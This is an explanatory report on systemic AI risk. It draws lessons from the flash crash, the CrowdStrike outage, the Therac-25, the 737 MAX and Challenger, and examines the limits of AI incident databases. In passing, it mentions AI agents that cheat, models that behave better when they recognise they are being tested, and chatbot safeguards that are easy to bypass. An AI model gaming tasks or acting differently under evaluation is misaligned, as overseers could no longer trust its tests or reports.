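1. At 2:32 p.m., in an already nervous market, a large investor started a program to sell $4.1 billion of futures, contracts whose value follows a share index. The program aimed to make up 9% of recent trading volume, whatever the price.
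2. High-speed trading firms bought the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster.
3. The price fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes.
4. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard stopped trading in the contract for five seconds, and the price began to recover.
5. Many firms' systems had meanwhile stopped trading in shares. So few buyers remained that some shares sold for a cent.
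6. By about 3 p.m., most shares were trading near their earlier prices again.

At the lowest point, nearly $1 trillion of market value had disappeared. The exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% above or below pre-crash prices, but they did not cancel sales made at a 50% loss. US prosecutors later charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he intended to cancel.

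### The CrowdStrike outage of 2024

CrowdStrike sells software that protects computers against attacks. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it sent its customers' Windows computers a small file to help detect new threats. According to the company's analysis, the file made the software look for a 21st item in a list of 20, which crashed the computer. CrowdStrike's automatic check missed the problem because of a bug, and the company sent the file to all these customers at once instead of trying it on a few first.

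CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then, Microsoft estimated, it had crashed 8.5 million computers. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but they included many at airlines, banks and hospitals. Technicians had to repair many by hand, and it took until 29 July to get about 99% of the affected systems back online.

Parametrix, an insurance company that monitors cloud services, estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and estimated its own losses at $500 million. Hospitals postponed operations, and emergency phone lines failed in several American states.

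An AI failure could share features of both cases. A supplier can change a model for all its customers at once, as CrowdStrike did with its file, and agents in different companies can react to one another within seconds, as the trading programs did. Recovery might be easier than in 2024, because many customers use a model on the supplier's servers, where the supplier can restore the previous version without anyone having to repair each customer's computers.

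But if an update made a model worse only at reading the kidney tests of elderly patients, hospitals might use it for months before anyone noticed a pattern. Restoring the old version would not help patients who had already received the wrong dose.

### How many firms share a supplier?

Some of the best figures come from finance. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulate British financial firms, published a survey in October 2026. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that in that survey, the three largest providers accounted for 79% of firms' reported cloud and computing relationships. The comparable share for cloud providers was 73% in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). Outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems firms considered most important, up from 35% in 2024, although the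 two surveys covered different sets of firms.

Only 24% of the firms said they understood these outside systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report on the survey.

Regulators may miss the same problems as the firms they supervise if both use the same AI models. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, 76% of financial firms and 48% of regulators used OpenAI's models. If a bank's model fails to flag a type of bad loan, an inspector who uses the same model may miss it too.

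However, there is a good case for sharing a supplier. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, argues in Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* that securing many different systems may partly be a matter of securing and updating one common layer of AI. A small hospital could benefit from a security team it couldn't afford by itself.

Suppose each of the 400 hospitals runs its own system, which fails for a day once every ten years. That makes an average of 40 hospital-days of failure a year, usually at one hospital at a time, so its neighbours can help. If a shared system fails for a day only once every 20 years, the average falls to 20 hospital-days a year. But all 400 hospitals then lose the system on the same day, and patients have nowhere else to go. The shared system could cause more deaths even though it fails half as often.

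### Agents that react to one another

In November 2026, the Bank of England warned that AI agents reacting to similar information could speed up movements of deposits and investments, leaving banks and regulators less time to respond. This could happen even if each agent worked as intended, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). For example, if thousands of customers' agents saw the same rumour about a bank, they could withdraw those customers' savings before the bank's managers had met.

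For now, this danger is mainly potential. In the October survey, 2% of the firms that answered the questions about agents had deployed agents with broad autonomy, and no more than 9% expected to let agents execute trades or initiate payments within a year. The Bank also considers the use of agents in critical financial functions to be limited. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the Bank will include threats from advanced AI in its 2027 test of how firms would cope with a serious disruption.

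### The outages of November 2026

A run of failures that month made many people suspect a common cause. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) lists the main failures.

| Date | Organisation | What failed | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft | Email and other workplace tools | A hidden defect in a network fix |
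| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration | US flights grounded for over four hours | A network malfunction |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Payments delayed | A software bug |
| 17 November | Apple | App Store and other services | An internal update |
| 17 November | National Security Agency | A classified internal network | Security patching, according to the director of national intelligence |

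United Airlines and Marriott also had outages that week. The US government and the companies said there was no evidence that the failures were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them, and Microsoft said that AI had not caused its outage.

Such a cluster can occur by chance. If outages big enough to make the news happen independently and average two a week, about one year in five will include a calendar week with seven or more. Journalists also look harder for outages after the first few, so they may report a problem with a hotel's website that they otherwise wouldn't.

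AI was indirectly connected to at least one of the failures. It had recently helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many of the world's websites, and organisations hurried to install the fixes. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems did not restart properly after the patching, and that this had happened at the National Security Agency. If AI keeps finding flaws in widely used software, many organisations will have to change their systems at the same time, with little time to test the changes.

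### Why everyone cuts the same margin

Competition can lead companies to shorten safety testing even when all of them would prefer to keep it. Suppose two companies sell AI systems to hospitals. If both test for six months, each earns $10 million. If only one cuts its testing to a month, it wins customers and earns $14 million, while the other earns $4 million. If both cut their testing, neither gains an advantage, accidents cost them money, and each earns $8 million. Each company earns more by cutting its testing, whatever the other does, but when both do so, each earns $2 million less than if both had tested for six months.

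Choosing a supplier can create a similar trap. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker yet leave everyone worse off when they all use it, because they then make the same mistakes.

Customers can punish a careless supplier by leaving, but switching is expensive and slow. CrowdStrike kept about 97% of its subscription business after the outage. A regulator could require both companies in the example to test for six months, so neither would lose customers by being careful. Such a rule is harder to impose on countries, since no regulator has authority over them.

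In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) argue that a country is more likely to accept risky automation if it fears losing its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Pressure to fight at machine speed could then turn an error into unintended escalation. But they think well-designed automation could give leaders more time to decide, and that cautious military bureaucracies are unlikely to be the first to use machine learning for nuclear operations.

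### When the investment fails

The way AI is financed could also cause a financial crisis, even if AI systems make no errors. The Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes this financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank expects the largest cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025. This is about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings.

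Financing is circular when, for example, a chipmaker invests $1 billion in an AI company that spends the money on its chips. The chipmaker's sales rise by $1 billion, although no outside customer has paid anything. If the AI company fails, the chipmaker loses both its investment and a buyer. The Bank warns that ties like these make trouble in one part of the financial system more likely to spread to others. It also judges that AI investment has supported global growth and that the British financial system has been resilient so far.

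Investment in AI can fail even when the AI works well. If it earns less than lenders expected, they could lose their money, and people could lose jobs and savings as a result. An AI system that wrongly empties people's accounts has failed, even if its maker is highly profitable. One kind of failure can lead to the other, for example if a bankrupt supplier shuts down a model that hospitals depend on.

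### Job loss

AI can also put people out of work while doing exactly what its buyer wanted. Any mistake then lies in how employers and governments respond, for instance by letting unemployment benefits run out before people can retrain.

The evidence on employment is mixed. In August 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University reported that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to less exposed work since late 2022. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied 25,000 Danish workers in exposed occupations through 2024 and found practically no effect on pay or hours. Both findings could be right if employers are hiring fewer beginners but keeping their current staff. But both studies cover a period before AI agents could often complete a day's work, so they are weak evidence about what will happen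 next.

Barak expects democratic governments to act if AI causes economic pain for most voters, and thinks policies planned in advance would work much better than a response to public anger. A government that suddenly had to process a million extra benefit claims might rush to automate the decisions and repeat the mistakes of Robodebt.

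## What accidents with earlier technologies show

People put software in charge of dangerous machines long before AI agents existed. The accidents that followed are often better documented than AI incidents, because investigators have had years to question engineers and read their memos. Other industries, such as aviation, also have decades of data on accidents and use, which AI does not yet have.

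### A safeguard replaced by software

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation machine for treating cancer. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave massive overdoses to six patients, at least three of whom died of their injuries. No authority officially investigated the accidents. In *Medical Devices*, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson uses lawsuits, government records and letters to reconstruct them and explain what went wrong.

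The machine could treat patients with electrons or with X-rays. Producing X-rays took a beam about 100 times as strong, which had to pass through a target and a filter on a turntable before it reached the patient. If the turntable was in the wrong position, the patient could receive a huge dose. Older machines had physical interlocks that kept the beam off unless everything was in place. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), replaced many of these with software checks.

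The best-documented accident happened in Tyler, Texas, on 21 March 1986:

1. The operator typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons, and quickly corrected it.
2. The screen confirmed the settings, so she started the beam.
3. The machine stopped, showed the message "Malfunction 54" and reported that the dose was too low.
4. She was used to harmless stops, so she pressed the key to continue. The video display was unplugged and the intercom was broken, so she didn't know that the patient was in pain and trying to get up.
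5. The patient had received an estimated 16,500 to 25,000 rads instead of 180. He died five months later.

An AECL engineer reportedly told the hospital that the machine could not overdose anyone. The hospital put it back into service on 7 April, and four days later the machine fatally overdosed another patient.

An older model, the Therac-20, contained the same programming error, but its physical interlocks had prevented any injuries, so nobody noticed the error. AECL had left software errors out of its safety analysis, and it estimated the chance that the computer would select the wrong mode at four in a billion without justifying the figure. The software had worked tens of thousands of times before it hurt anyone, which made people trust it too much.

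Hospital staff, not the manufacturer AECL, found the problems with the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine and pressed for a solution. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes how AECL eventually added a circuit that shut off the beam after a single dangerous pulse, whatever the software did. A company uses the same kind of safeguard when it removes an AI agent's ability to delete a database instead of telling it not to.

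### Pilots who didn't know about the software

Boeing developed the 737 MAX under heavy pressure to compete with a new Airbus model. The plane's larger engines affected its stability, so Boeing added MCAS, software that automatically pushed the nose down in certain conditions. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the plane had two, and most pilots didn't know the software existed.

Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. Both planes were Boeing 737 MAXs, and in both a faulty sensor repeatedly triggered MCAS, flight-control software that pushed the nose down. The fullest American account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

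The Lion Air plane had the same fault on its previous flight. A third pilot riding in the cockpit realised that the crew could cut the power to the part of the tail that MCAS was moving, and they landed safely. But the captain didn't record this remedy in the maintenance log. The next day's crew counteracted the software more than 20 times without knowing about it.

Boeing had evidence of the danger. One of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume pilots will respond within four seconds. In 2016, a Boeing employee authorised to act for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) raised concerns about faulty sensor data and repeated activation, but never passed them on to the agency.

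Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, which is harsh about both Boeing and the FAA. Still, it draws on about 600,000 pages of records that make it hard to blame the crashes on the pilots alone. Boeing and the FAA have suggested that the plane's approval complied with the rules, but if it did, compliance was not enough to make the plane safe.

### Warnings that never reached the top

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, seals had failed in a joint of the right booster rocket. The seals were rubber rings meant to keep hot gas from escaping.

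Engineers had worried about these seals for more than eight years. In a 1977 test, the joint opened under pressure, although its designers had expected it to close. Leon Ray, a NASA engineer, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". On the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, hot gas damaged one of the rings. The presidential commission found that NASA and the booster's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, responded to the growing evidence by increasing the amount of damage they considered acceptable.

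In July 1985, NASA placed a formal constraint on launches because of the booster seals, and a project manager then waived it for six flights in a row. The evening before *Challenger*'s launch, Thiokol recommended against launching below 53°F, and the forecast was for about 26°F. Thiokol's managers reversed the recommendation over their engineers' objections. The officials who made the final decision knew about neither the waivers nor the objections. The commission concluded that these officials would very probably have postponed the launch if they had known all the facts.

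Space shuttles' safe landings with damaged O-rings were weak evidence that the damage didn't matter, though each one seemed to show that. *Challenger* was lost on only the 25th shuttle mission, and if each flight had a 4% chance of disaster, the first 24 would all succeed about 38% of the time.

### Harm that took years to notice

Most of the harm from thalidomide happened before anyone had identified the danger. The West German company Grünenthal began selling the drug as a sedative in October 1957, and many women took it for morning sickness. More than 10,000 children were born with severe defects, such as shortened or missing limbs, and many died soon after birth. Two doctors, Widukind Lenz in Germany and William McBride in Australia, separately linked the defects to the drug in 1961. Grünenthal withdrew it in West Germany that November. A criminal trial of company staff ended in 1970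 without a verdict.

Months passed between a mother's dose and the birth, and doctors then had to see enough unusual cases to suspect a common cause, while sales kept growing. If the number of people using a product doubles every month and its harm takes eight months to appear, 256 times as many people will be using it when the first victim's injury becomes visible as when that victim started.

An AI product can spread that quickly, and some of its possible effects, such as emotional dependence or fading skills, might take years to show. Releasing a system in stages limits this kind of harm only if the developer waits long enough between stages.

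The United States largely avoided the birth defects that thalidomide caused elsewhere because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at its drug regulator, refused to approve the drug without better evidence that it was safe. She didn't know about the birth defects, but her caution worked because the company had to show her that the drug was safe before selling it.

### Six causes inside organisations

*Unsafe at any AUC*, a July 2026 paper by Joshua Kroll and his co-authors, argues that disasters such as *Challenger* and Chernobyl happen when social, political and economic factors keep organisations from acting on known hazards. The paper describes six recurring causes and finds signs of all of them in the AI industry.

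| Cause | Earlier example | Counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Poor risk perception: people underestimate dangers or get used to them | *Challenger* | Treating good test scores as proof of safety |
| Incentives: growth and deadlines outweigh safety | Boeing 737 MAX | Safety reviewers who cannot block a release |
| Permanent rush: delays eat into safety margins | Chernobyl | Trial versions on which essential services come to depend |
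| No bad news: staff hide problems, or managers ignore them | Silicon Valley Bank | Companies that sideline research on harm |
| Safe parts in an unsafe system | Chernobyl | Relying on filters added to a model |
| Kicking the can: designers leave the hard decisions, and the blame, to operators | Uber's fatal crash in Arizona | A nurse who gets the blame for a chatbot's bad advice |

Silicon Valley Bank shows how an organisation can receive a warning and make itself less able to act on it. The bank's risk staff found that rising interest rates would endanger its investments, then changed the assumptions in their risk model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss and its customers rushed to withdraw their money.

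At Chernobyl, managers postponed a safety test until late at night so that nearby factories could keep their power and meet production targets. The late shift took over without recognising that the situation was dangerous.

The claim that people knew about the hazards is convincing for *Challenger* and the 737 MAX, but it fits thalidomide poorly. The Therac-25 is in between. Its engineers knew that a turntable in the wrong position could be deadly, but not that quick typing could put it there. Similarly, an AI company can know that its agents cheat without knowing what they will do next.

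Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. After an accident, investigators look for memos warning of it, but they have little reason to count warnings about accidents that never happened. A manager who stopped work after every warning might never launch anything. NASA's failure is easier to judge because the agency had physical evidence of damage from several flights and kept flying with the same joint.

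### Were these accidents inevitable?

If people knew about the hazards, they could have prevented the accidents. This seems to conflict with Perrow's theory that accidents are inevitable in some systems. But Kroll and his co-authors also call failure "normal" and write that organisations can reduce risk but never eliminate it.

Both views can be right, because each accident can be avoidable even if an accident somewhere is almost certain. NASA could have saved *Challenger*'s crew by delaying the launch until the weather was warmer. But if many organisations run dangerous systems, one will probably dismiss a warning of a fatal danger eventually, even if each rarely does so.

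Organisations can make such lapses rarer, as the US Navy did with its submarines. After the *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people on board, the navy created a safety programme called SUBSAFE. Under the programme, it bases decisions on checkable evidence and does not accept estimates of how unlikely a failure is. *The Therac-25* (Leveson, 2017) reports that the navy lost a submarine every three years on average before SUBSAFE, and has lost none of the submarines in the programme in the 54 years since.

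At the old rate, the navy would have expected to lose 18 submarines in that time, and the chance of losing none would have been about one in 66 million. Luck can't explain the improvement, though better submarines and other changes in the navy may have contributed alongside SUBSAFE.

SUBSAFE's record is slightly less clean if it includes the submarine *Scorpion*, which sank in 1968 with 99 men aboard. Leveson evidently doesn't count it as a SUBSAFE submarine, but *Unsafe at any AUC* calls it the only ship under the programme lost in an accident. The navy had cut safety work from its overhaul to return it to service sooner, so its loss suggests what can happen when an organisation makes an exception. Even if the loss counts, the record is far better than it was before the programme.

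### Safer per mile, but more deaths

The navy has few submarines, so a safer programme could end its losses almost completely. But when use of a technology grows quickly, deaths can rise even as each use becomes much safer. This has happened on American roads, according to US government figures.

| Year | Miles driven | Deaths | Deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1921 | 55 billion | 13,253 | 24.1 |
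| 1972 | 1,260 billion | 54,589 | 4.3 |
| 2011 | 2,950 billion | 32,479 | 1.1 |
| 2023 | 3,247 billion | 40,901 | 1.3 |

Between 1921 and 1972, the US traffic death rate per mile driven fell by 82%. But Americans drove 23 times as far, so four times as many people died. Total deaths fell after 1972 because safety improved faster than driving grew. They have risen since 2011, so this progress can reverse.

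Much of the early fall in the US road death rate came before carmakers had to install seat belts. Better roads, brakes and traffic rules probably all helped. In 1965, Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* criticized the industry for blaming crashes on drivers and ignoring the design of its cars. Congress introduced national vehicle standards the following year. The US road safety agency estimates that vehicle safety equipment saved more than 600,000 lives between 1960 and 2012, over half of them through seat belts. Laws against drunk driving and better emergency care also reduced deaths.

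Commercial aviation safety improved faster. Arnold Barnett, who studies aviation safety at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, estimates that the worldwide risk of death fell from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. This 39-fold improvement exceeded the growth in passenger numbers, so fewer people died. Better engines, cockpit warnings and training helped, as did independent investigations and systems that let crews report near misses without fear of punishment. Those reports matter because crews' records can be incomplete, as the Lion Air captain's log entry was.

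Steam boilers also became safer once people agreed on how to build and inspect them. In 1905, a boiler explosion destroyed a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. The state introduced boiler rules within a few years, and American engineers published a common code in 1915. Explosions became much rarer as other states adopted similar rules, even though boilers ran at higher pressures.

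Each of these improvements required people to record accidents, find their causes and make manufacturers or operators change what they did. AI's error rates are unlikely to fall as steeply unless AI companies do the same.

### Could AI have a Hindenburg?

In February 2026, the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge gave a Royal Society prize lecture on the limits of current AI, *This is not the AI we were promised* (2026). The same day, The Guardian's *Warning AI race to market raises risk of Hindenburg-style disaster* (2026) reported his view that a "Hindenburg moment" for AI was "very plausible", meaning a disaster that would shatter confidence in AI around the world. He blamed commercial pressure to release products before companies have tested them properly, and cited chatbots whose safeguards are easy to bypass.

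The *Hindenburg* was a German passenger airship filled with hydrogen. It caught fire while landing in New Jersey on 6 May 1937, and 36 people died. Airlines never returned to large passenger airships.

The comparison is weakest on haste, because the *Hindenburg*'s builders had decades of experience and their earlier *Graf Zeppelin* had flown more than a million miles without injuring a passenger. They knew that hydrogen burns and had planned to use helium, but the United States, which controlled almost all of the supply, banned its export. The *Hindenburg* is therefore a better example of a known hazard than of an untested product. The 737 MAX would have better supported Wooldridge's argument about commercial pressure.

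It is also doubtful that the *Hindenburg* fire alone destroyed a healthy airship industry. Airships had already had worse accidents, including the loss of the US Navy's *Akron* in 1933, which killed 73 people, and aeroplanes were about to replace them on the Atlantic route anyway. The two 737 MAX crashes killed almost ten times as many people as the *Hindenburg*, but airlines kept flying jets, and the MAX returned to service after Boeing changed it.

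Nuclear power is a closer match for what Wooldridge fears. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) describes the harm from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island as too small to measure, yet no new American nuclear plant began construction for decades. But utilities had already cancelled many planned plants before the accident. A disaster seems most likely to end a technology that is already in trouble or easy to replace. Because AI has so many uses and suppliers, a disaster would more probably end one product or use than AI as a whole.

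flyingpenguin's blog post *The Hindenburg of AI Crashes Every Day, and Nobody Cares* objects that AI disasters are already happening and that Wooldridge makes them sound like a future event. Road deaths support part of this objection. In 2023, road crashes killed about three times as many people in the US each day as died on the *Hindenburg*, yet hardly anyone proposed giving up cars. AI could likewise cause a lot of hardship without any single event that shocks the public. But harm that is already happening doesn't make a larger disaster less likely, so both need attention.

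### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Kroll and his co-authors reject the idea that AI is too new for traditional safety methods. They are largely right about organisations, since managers at an AI company can ignore an engineer's warning for the same reasons as managers at NASA. Accident rates from earlier technologies are much harder to apply to AI.

One reason is the breadth of AI's uses. A boiler inspector could learn most of the ways boilers fail, but a single language model may draft a tenant's letter and order a patient's drugs. A good record in one of these jobs is weak evidence of safety in the other, just as the Therac-20's record was weak evidence of the Therac-25's safety.

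AI also changes faster than aircraft do. Airlines fly the same type of aircraft for decades, so an investigation's findings apply to planes still in service. If an AI company replaces its model every six months and an investigation takes 18 months, the company will have replaced the model three times by the time the investigation ends. The findings may still reveal problems in how the company works, but the accident rate will be for a model that few people use.

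Other technologies also come in identical copies. Every 737 MAX had the same flawed software, but the flaw became dangerous only when a sensor failed, so the crashes were months apart. Copies of an AI model can all make the same mistake on the same day. Unlike a boiler under inspection, an AI model may also behave better if it recognises that it is being tested.

AI has the advantage that developers can correct a model quickly. An AI company can restore an earlier model within hours, at least on its own servers, whereas American airlines could not carry passengers on the 737 MAX for about 20 months after the FAA grounded it.

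A quick correction can also be wrong. After an earlier overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL blamed a faulty switch, although its engineers could not reproduce the failure. According to Leveson, the company then cited a calculation that its repair had made the machine 100,000 times safer, but the overdoses continued. Leveson and Turner point out that fixing individual software errors as they were found did not make the Therac-25 safe.

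### What a fair comparison would include

Famous disasters are a poor basis for estimating how often new technologies go badly wrong. AI Impacts deliberately collected events that campaigners used to argue for new policies, so its list includes the cloning of Dolly the sheep, which hurt nobody. A list chosen this way leaves out most technologies that spread without much public attention.

The same problem affects the six organisational causes. Suppose 800 of 1,000 companies rush their work and the other 200 are careful, and 1% of each group has a disaster. An investigator who studies the ten disasters will find that eight involved rushing, even though rushing made no difference. In reality, rushing probably does add risk, but studying only disasters can't show how much.

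For a fairer comparison, a researcher would choose the technologies before looking at their accidents. She could take everything that reached a tenth of American homes or workplaces within 20 years of going on sale, which might include refrigerators, microwave ovens and photocopiers as well as cars. She would follow each for the same number of years and record how much people used it, as well as deaths, lesser harm and near misses. She would also count warnings that proved wrong and products that companies withdrew before they hurt anyone. To test the six causes, she would compare each company that had a disaster with similar companies that did not.

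This would better show how often a widely used product causes a serious accident and which precautions help. It would still be of little use for judging a technology that can do many different jobs and act by itself. Steam power, electricity and computers come closest to AI's breadth, but three cases are too few to give a reliable rate of serious accidents.

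## Estimating likelihood from recorded incidents

The rate at which an AI system causes harm is the number of harmful events divided by the number of times the system was used. If a hospital's AI system has caused three overdoses, its managers need to know whether it has prepared 3,000 drug orders or three million. For most AI systems, nobody publishes the number of uses, and the count of harmful events is incomplete.

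Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw count mixes three things:

recorded incidents = uses × harmful events per use × share of harmful events that reach the record.

Suppose a database lists 100 incidents from 10 million uses of a product in one year, and 200 from 40 million uses in the next. Recorded incidents doubled but use quadrupled, so the rate halved, from one in 100,000 uses to one in 200,000. This assumes that the database captured the same share of incidents in both years. If growing press interest raised that share from 10% to 20%, the true number of incidents stayed at 1,000 and the rate fell by three-quarters. If the share instead dropped from 20% to 10%, the true number rose from 500 to 2,000 and the rate didn't change.

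### How many incidents are there?

The number of recorded incidents depends on the collection. Volunteers submit cases to the AI Incident Database, and human editors check them. According to *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), the editors had numbered 1,618 incidents by the end of July 2026. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (*AIM*), which uses software to find cases in the news. *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) also used software, and grouped 264,776 news reports into 54,386 incidents.

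| Collection | What it includes | Total |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harm and near misses | 1,618 by the end of July 2026 |
| OECD monitor | News of harm, and of hazards that could lead to it | About 19,500 on 2 December 2026 |
| RiskNet | News reports of specific AI risk events | 54,386, from reports up to 2025 |

According to MIT's *How is AI harming us?*, the university's much-quoted incident tracker uses a language model to classify 1,600 incidents from the AI Incident Database, so it is not a fourth collection.

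The OECD total includes many hazards, which are events that have hurt nobody. When Mengesha and colleagues checked, hazards made up 5,312 of the monitor's 14,530 entries, or 37%. Two examples from 1 December 2026 are a former OpenAI researcher's warning that AI could make asset prices collapse, and a plan by Nvidia and SpaceX to put a data centre into orbit. A count of actual harm has to exclude such entries.

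Another reason Zhang and colleagues' total is probably too high is that their software sometimes counts one incident as several. When they tested it on reports of 351 known incidents, it sorted the reports into 476 groups. If it split incidents at the same rate across the whole collection, the true number would be about 40,000. But the software missed about a quarter of the reports that described a specific event, so the total leaves out some incidents.

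### What distorts the counts

Mengesha and colleagues describe six steps between a harm and a database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, create a record and pass it to someone who reports it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the case has to fit its definition of an incident. Suppose a robotaxi crash has a 90% chance of getting through each step, and a wrongly refused benefit claim has a 50% chance. About 53% of the crashes would reach the database, but only 1.6% of the refusals. If there were 1,000 crashes and 10,000 refusals, the database would contain about 531 crashes and 156 refusals.

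Editors' interests also affect which incidents are recorded. Atherton noticed reports of faked videos around Kosovo's election and searched local coverage for earlier cases. As a result, at least 15 of the 148 incidents added between May and July 2026 concern Kosovo, a country of under two million people. Political influence operations were the second-largest group in that batch, and at least 14 of the 25 came from Kosovo. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of frequency. The date an incident was added can also mislead, since the batch includes a wrongful arrest from 2021.

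Duplicates are a bigger problem in automated collections. The OECD monitor listed the same faked video of an Indian actress twice within two days in October, and a hack at the lender Hyundai Capital appeared in at least two entries. The monitor's software groups articles within a four-day window, so it can record a follow-up story a week later as a new incident. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

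The opposite problem is that a single entry can cover many victims. One incident in the AI Incident Database covers more than 8,000 people whom the messaging service Discord reportedly banned by mistake, while another covers one Florida couple whom scammers approached with a fake picture of their missing puppy. Robodebt would also count as one incident, even though the government refunded about 381,000 people. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) lists as unsolved whether analysts should record one incident or many when one model repeats a failure.

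Counting victims has the same difficulty. For the same question about chatbots and self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues estimated that the AI Incident Database described two harmful conversations for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Nearly all of the increase came from two entries about general patterns, one of them based on OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts.

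It is often unclear whether AI caused the harm. The database accepts allegations, such as a claim that an AI-enabled navigation system contributed to a patient's stroke during sinus surgery. Strokes can also happen in operations without AI, so researchers would need to compare the stroke rate in similar operations with and without the system. The same applies to chatbots with hundreds of millions of users, some of whom will go through a crisis in any given week whatever the chatbot tells them.

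Even judgements of an incident's severity are unreliable. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two experts separately rated the severity of ten incidents. Their agreement scored only 0.31, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Language models matched the experts' agreed ratings about as well, but this is a low standard. A reported 20% rise in severe incidents could easily be due to a change in who rated them.

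Growing use and press attention both push up the number of recorded AI incidents. Globaia, citing Stanford's AI Index, reports that the AI Incident Database had fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022 and 362 in 2025. ChatGPT alone grew from 140 million weekly users in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025. The OECD notes that AI incidents have recently received more press attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. The rise in reports therefore doesn't show that AI has become more dangerous per use, and the falling share doesn't show that it has become safer, because the number of news articles about AI is a poor measure of how much people use it.

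### Which error is most common?

How incident databases rank the kinds of AI mistakes depends on who collected the cases and how they grouped them, though people often quote these databases to show which kinds are most likely. The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page sorts 988 of the database's incidents into MIT's categories, which Zhang and colleagues also used.

| Type of risk | AI Incident Database | RiskNet |
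|---|---|---|
| Lack of capability or robustness | 25.6% | 19.8% |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 19.5% | 11.8% |
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 11.6% | At most 5.9% |
| False or misleading information | 10.6% | 11.1% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | At most 8.5% | 18.2% |

Cyberattacks and weapons are more than twice as prominent in RiskNet. This may be partly because about two-thirds of its reports came from a commercial collection of negative Chinese news about AI.

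The ranking of incident types also depends on how they are grouped. Lack of capability is the most common type in the AI Incident Database, with 253 of the 988 incidents. But when the types are combined into MIT's seven broad domains, malicious use comes first with 283 incidents, ahead of failures and limitations of AI systems with 261. MIT finds the same order in its newer tracker data, and classifies about half of all incidents as intentional.

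MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* also reports that the share of incidents due to lack of capability has fallen every year since 2021. This may only be because reports of other incidents have grown faster, so it doesn't show that AI has become more reliable. For example, if capability failures rise from 100 out of 200 incidents to 200 out of 800, their share falls from 50% to 25% even though there are twice as many. According to TIME, reports of malicious use have grown eightfold since 2022, which could by itself lower the share of capability failures.

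An incident database can show that a kind of error is possible and how it happens. It can also give a minimum number of cases, if someone has removed duplicates and checked that AI was involved. But it cannot show whether a chatbot's user is more likely to be harmed by a wrong answer or by misplaced reliance on a right one, because news outlets report one of these errors much more often than the other.

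### When nothing has gone wrong yet

Sometimes there are no harmful events to count. A simple formula, the rule of three, shows how much a clean record can prove. To find the highest rate of harm per use, p, that is still reasonably compatible with n harmless uses, set the chance of such a record, (1 − p)ⁿ, to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After n uses without harm, one can be 95% confident that the rate of harm is no higher than about 3/n.

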